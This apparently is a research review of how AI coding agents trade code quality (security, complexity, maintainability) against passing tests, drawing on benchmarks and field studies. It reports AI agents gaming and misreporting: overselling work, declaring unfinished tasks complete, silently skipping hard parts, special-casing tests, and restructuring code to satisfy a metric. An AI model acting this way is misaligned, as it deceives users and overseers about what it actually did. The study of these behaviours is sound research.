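The ten strongest models wrote working but insecure code on 38% to 44% of the tasks. The three weakest did so on only 25% to 27%, because so few of their solutions worked. The secure share of working solutions rises from 13–18% in the weakest models to 60% in the strongest. A general sacrifice of security should have lowered this share. The averages don't rule out a sacrifice on particular kinds of task, such as the database queries in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

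These rates also don't describe ordinary programming, because the benchmark includes only features whose security a human had got wrong. The original developers' first attempts would therefore score zero, and a model that had learned common human mistakes would do worst on these tasks. The evidence on pull requests (proposed changes to a project) is mixed. Kadam cites one study in which a language model flagged at least one possible security weakness in 38.9% of pull requests from five agents. In another study Kadam cites, agents' code was less likely than comparable human code to contain a possible weakness (odds ratio 0.63).

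*SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents that produced insecure solutions were less likely to plan for, implement or test security needs that the request didn't state. It then fine-tuned models on examples with explicit security planning and testing, and followed this with reinforcement learning. The trained models completed more tasks both correctly and securely, including tasks with kinds of weakness that were absent from training. They also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a general benchmark of software repair. If making code more secure had made it less correct, general performance should have fallen. The result is consistent with neglect, though the extra training could also have taught skills that hid a small loss in general performance.

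### Code that agents keep extending

Most benchmarks stop once a program passes, so they can't show how hard it will be to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier decisions in 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, then three more languages. At each checkpoint the agent gets its earlier code but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. An agent whose first version works only for Python will have to rewrite much of it later.

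Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is usually one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function f gets a mass

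$$\mathrm{mass}(f)=\mathrm{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\mathrm{lines}(f)}$$

and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20 and ten functions of 16 lines with a CC of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 160 together, so erosion is 200/360, or 0.56.

None of the 15 agents passed every test for any problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model wrote a nearly identical branch for each of seven command-line options.

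Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-written Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19) and 2.0 times as eroded (0.68 against 0.34). Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint in the agents' code and by 0.005 from one sampled commit (a saved change) to the next in the median human repository. These rates may not be comparable, since a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a commit may only fix a typo.

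More importantly, the agents' programs are compared with human repositories, not with the reference model's code. Many of those repositories have had years of review and repair, while the agents' programs are new and unreviewed. A model also learns from scripts that people wrote once and abandoned, so its code may have been worse than these repositories even before reinforcement learning.

Code quality doesn't decline steadily across successive models from the same company. Erosion fell from 0.73 in OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 in its GPT 5.5, but rose slightly from 0.70 in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 in Opus 4.7. Kadam later measured 0.33 for Opus 5.5, 0.35 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol, all close to the human average. The three weakest of Kadam's thirteen models scored 0.56 or 0.57.

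These scores depend a good deal on the setup, however. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 0.42 in Kadam's test, but *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) implies a score of about 0.56 or more for the same model by the final checkpoint, under a slightly different version of the measure. It is too early to conclude that the best models now match human repositories.

### Whether less complex code costs correctness

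Orlanski and colleagues also tested a prompt that listed bad coding habits to avoid. It lowered erosion by 34% to 58% in three OpenAI models, but in most cases the code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint. The share of checkpoints at which every test passed stayed at 11.2% for GPT 5.3 Codex, but fell from 10.7% to 9.2% for GPT 5.4 and from 14.8% to 9.2% for GPT 5.5. These drops are weak evidence of a trade-off, because the largest amounts to 11 checkpoints out of 196 and the figures without the prompt come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the loss.

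A more careful experiment found little or no downside. Each time an agent changed a file, Chapados and colleagues measured its code and sent the agent a short report listing every changed function with a CC above 6, with instructions to bring each one under that limit. A control group received the same instructions equally often, but without the measurements. They tested two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

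On SlopCodeBench, erosion in the control group ranged from 0.05 for Haiku to 0.70 for Luna. With the reports, it stayed at about 0.02 or less at every checkpoint. The version that also reported untested lines changed the share of hidden tests passed by an average of −1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1. When missing results were counted as failures, the change was −4.0 points and the interval excluded zero. On two other benchmarks, the average change was about +3 points, also within the margin of error. Agents can therefore remove nearly all the measured erosion while losing at most a few points of correctness, and perhaps none.

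Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. In the example above, dividing the large function into four with a CC of 5 or 6 each lowers erosion from 0.56 to zero, although together they still contain all 19 of its decisions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for three of the models. Still, total branching in those models' code fell by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real.

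Reports on untested lines alone had a side effect. They raised erosion by 0.06 on average, so improving one omitted quality made another worse.

This slack shows what a trained model can do when something measures its code, but not how training produced the code it writes by default. As in the database experiment by Yao and colleagues, a finished model can write good code with little sacrifice even if training on tests pushed it toward worse code.

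### Effects in real projects

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) used Cursor configuration files to identify 806 GitHub projects that adopted the editor between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared how each project changed after adoption with how similar projects without Cursor changed over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, provided the two would have developed alike without Cursor.

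In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. The decline in quality lasted longer, with static analysis warnings rising by 30% and total code complexity by 42%. He et al. also estimated that these increases slowed later development.

Most of that increase came from having more code. After He and colleagues controlled for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. The result for warnings resembles neglect, with ordinary human code as the default. The extra 9% of complexity is harder to classify, since it could come from the model or from developers who reviewed large changes less carefully.

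The study provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. Many of these adoptions came before training on test results was widespread, and developers could choose among models from several companies. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools.

For current models, FrontierCode gives an idea of how much quality matters once a patch works. Kadam compared the share of correct patches with a score that also takes quality into account. The score was 1.3 to 7.6 points lower for the ten strongest models. For Claude Opus 5.5, it was 53.1 against 59.2, a relative loss of about 10%. Across all thirteen models, the relative loss was between 8% and 15% and showed no clear trend as capability rose, though it should have grown if sacrifice deepened with capability.

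In a study that He and colleagues cite, developers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that Claude Code had written. But acceptance is a weak test of quality, because a reviewer may miss a security hole or a slow algorithm, and people may have improved the code first.

### Apparent success or average code

Ryan Greenblatt offered a more worrying explanation in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt finds that models oversell their work, play down problems and declare unfinished tasks complete. Greenblatt suggests that they are "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that they try to look as if they have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. Greenblatt thinks most of this probably comes from an assortment of habits rather than a single coherent goal, and that these habits did well in training mainly because graders couldn't properly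 check the work on some tasks. On this account, a model would sacrifice any quality that graders can't see whenever keeping that quality would get in the way of looking finished.

The best evidence comes from which parts of a task models skip. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some further questions, and it often left out substantial parts without saying so. It tended to skip the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail and success was harder to check. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. Ignorance of what the user wanted doesn't explain this pattern well. Kadam cites related evidence from a benchmark designed to catch programs that special-case their tests, where GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks.

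But Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from personal use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on very difficult or hard-to-check tasks, often with agents running unsupervised for a long time. Greenblatt expects far less of this behaviour in ordinary software work with a person closely involved, and put the chance of a large reduction within a year at about 70%. Some of it may also have a simpler cause. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, which training may have taught it to do. And a slow or convoluted program that legitimately passes its tests isn't evidence of an attempt to mislead.

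A milder explanation is that models write average code because they aren't asked for better. The strongest support comes from the control group in Chapados and colleagues' study, where a repeated reminder without any measurements lowered erosion for Claude Haiku 5.5 from about 0.43 to 0.05. The model could evidently already write less eroded code. The other three models improved less, but each by at least 0.13. The insecure agents in *SecureVibe*, which often failed to plan for unstated security needs, also fit this explanation.

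Asking for quality doesn't always work. When Kadam added a general instruction about quality to a single request, maintainability warnings rose on all four models tested, by 4 to 7 per thousand lines. Complexity hardly changed, and the speed score fell at least slightly on every model. In the original SusVibes study, most working solutions remained insecure even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability. Models seem to need specific instructions, repeated reminders or measurements of their own code, and sometimes they lack the skill.

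For short programs and ordinary features, the milder explanation fits better, because quality mostly holds steady or improves as models get stronger, and agents can often improve it without giving up much. Greenblatt's account is more convincing where success is hard to check. Maintainability falls between the two, since tests can show whether today's feature works but not whether next year's will be easy to add. The split functions are compatible with both explanations. The agents improved the number more than the code, but the report's only instruction was to get each function under the limit.

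### Extreme or mediocre

The averages for the strongest models are far above the minimum that the theorems predict for an omitted quality. About 60% of Claude Opus 5.5's working solutions on SusVibes are secure, even though the tasks were chosen for their difficulty. In the tests by Jing and colleagues, at least three-quarters of each leading model's correct programs beat the slow baseline. The weakest models have the lowest security rates, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models increasingly sacrificed security as they improved.

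GPT-6 Luna's erosion on SlopCodeBench is the score closest to an extreme. Without reminders, functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10 held roughly 83% or more of its programs' complexity. But a few reports brought that share almost to zero with no detectable loss of correctness, so a conflict with passing tests is unlikely to have kept it high.

These mediocre averages don't refute the theorems, which assume complete optimisation and no slack. Averages can also hide extremes on particular tasks. A model whose working solutions are 60% secure might write each feature securely six times out of ten, or it might always secure some features and never secure others. Sacrifice on particular tasks would produce the second pattern, but the published averages are consistent with both.
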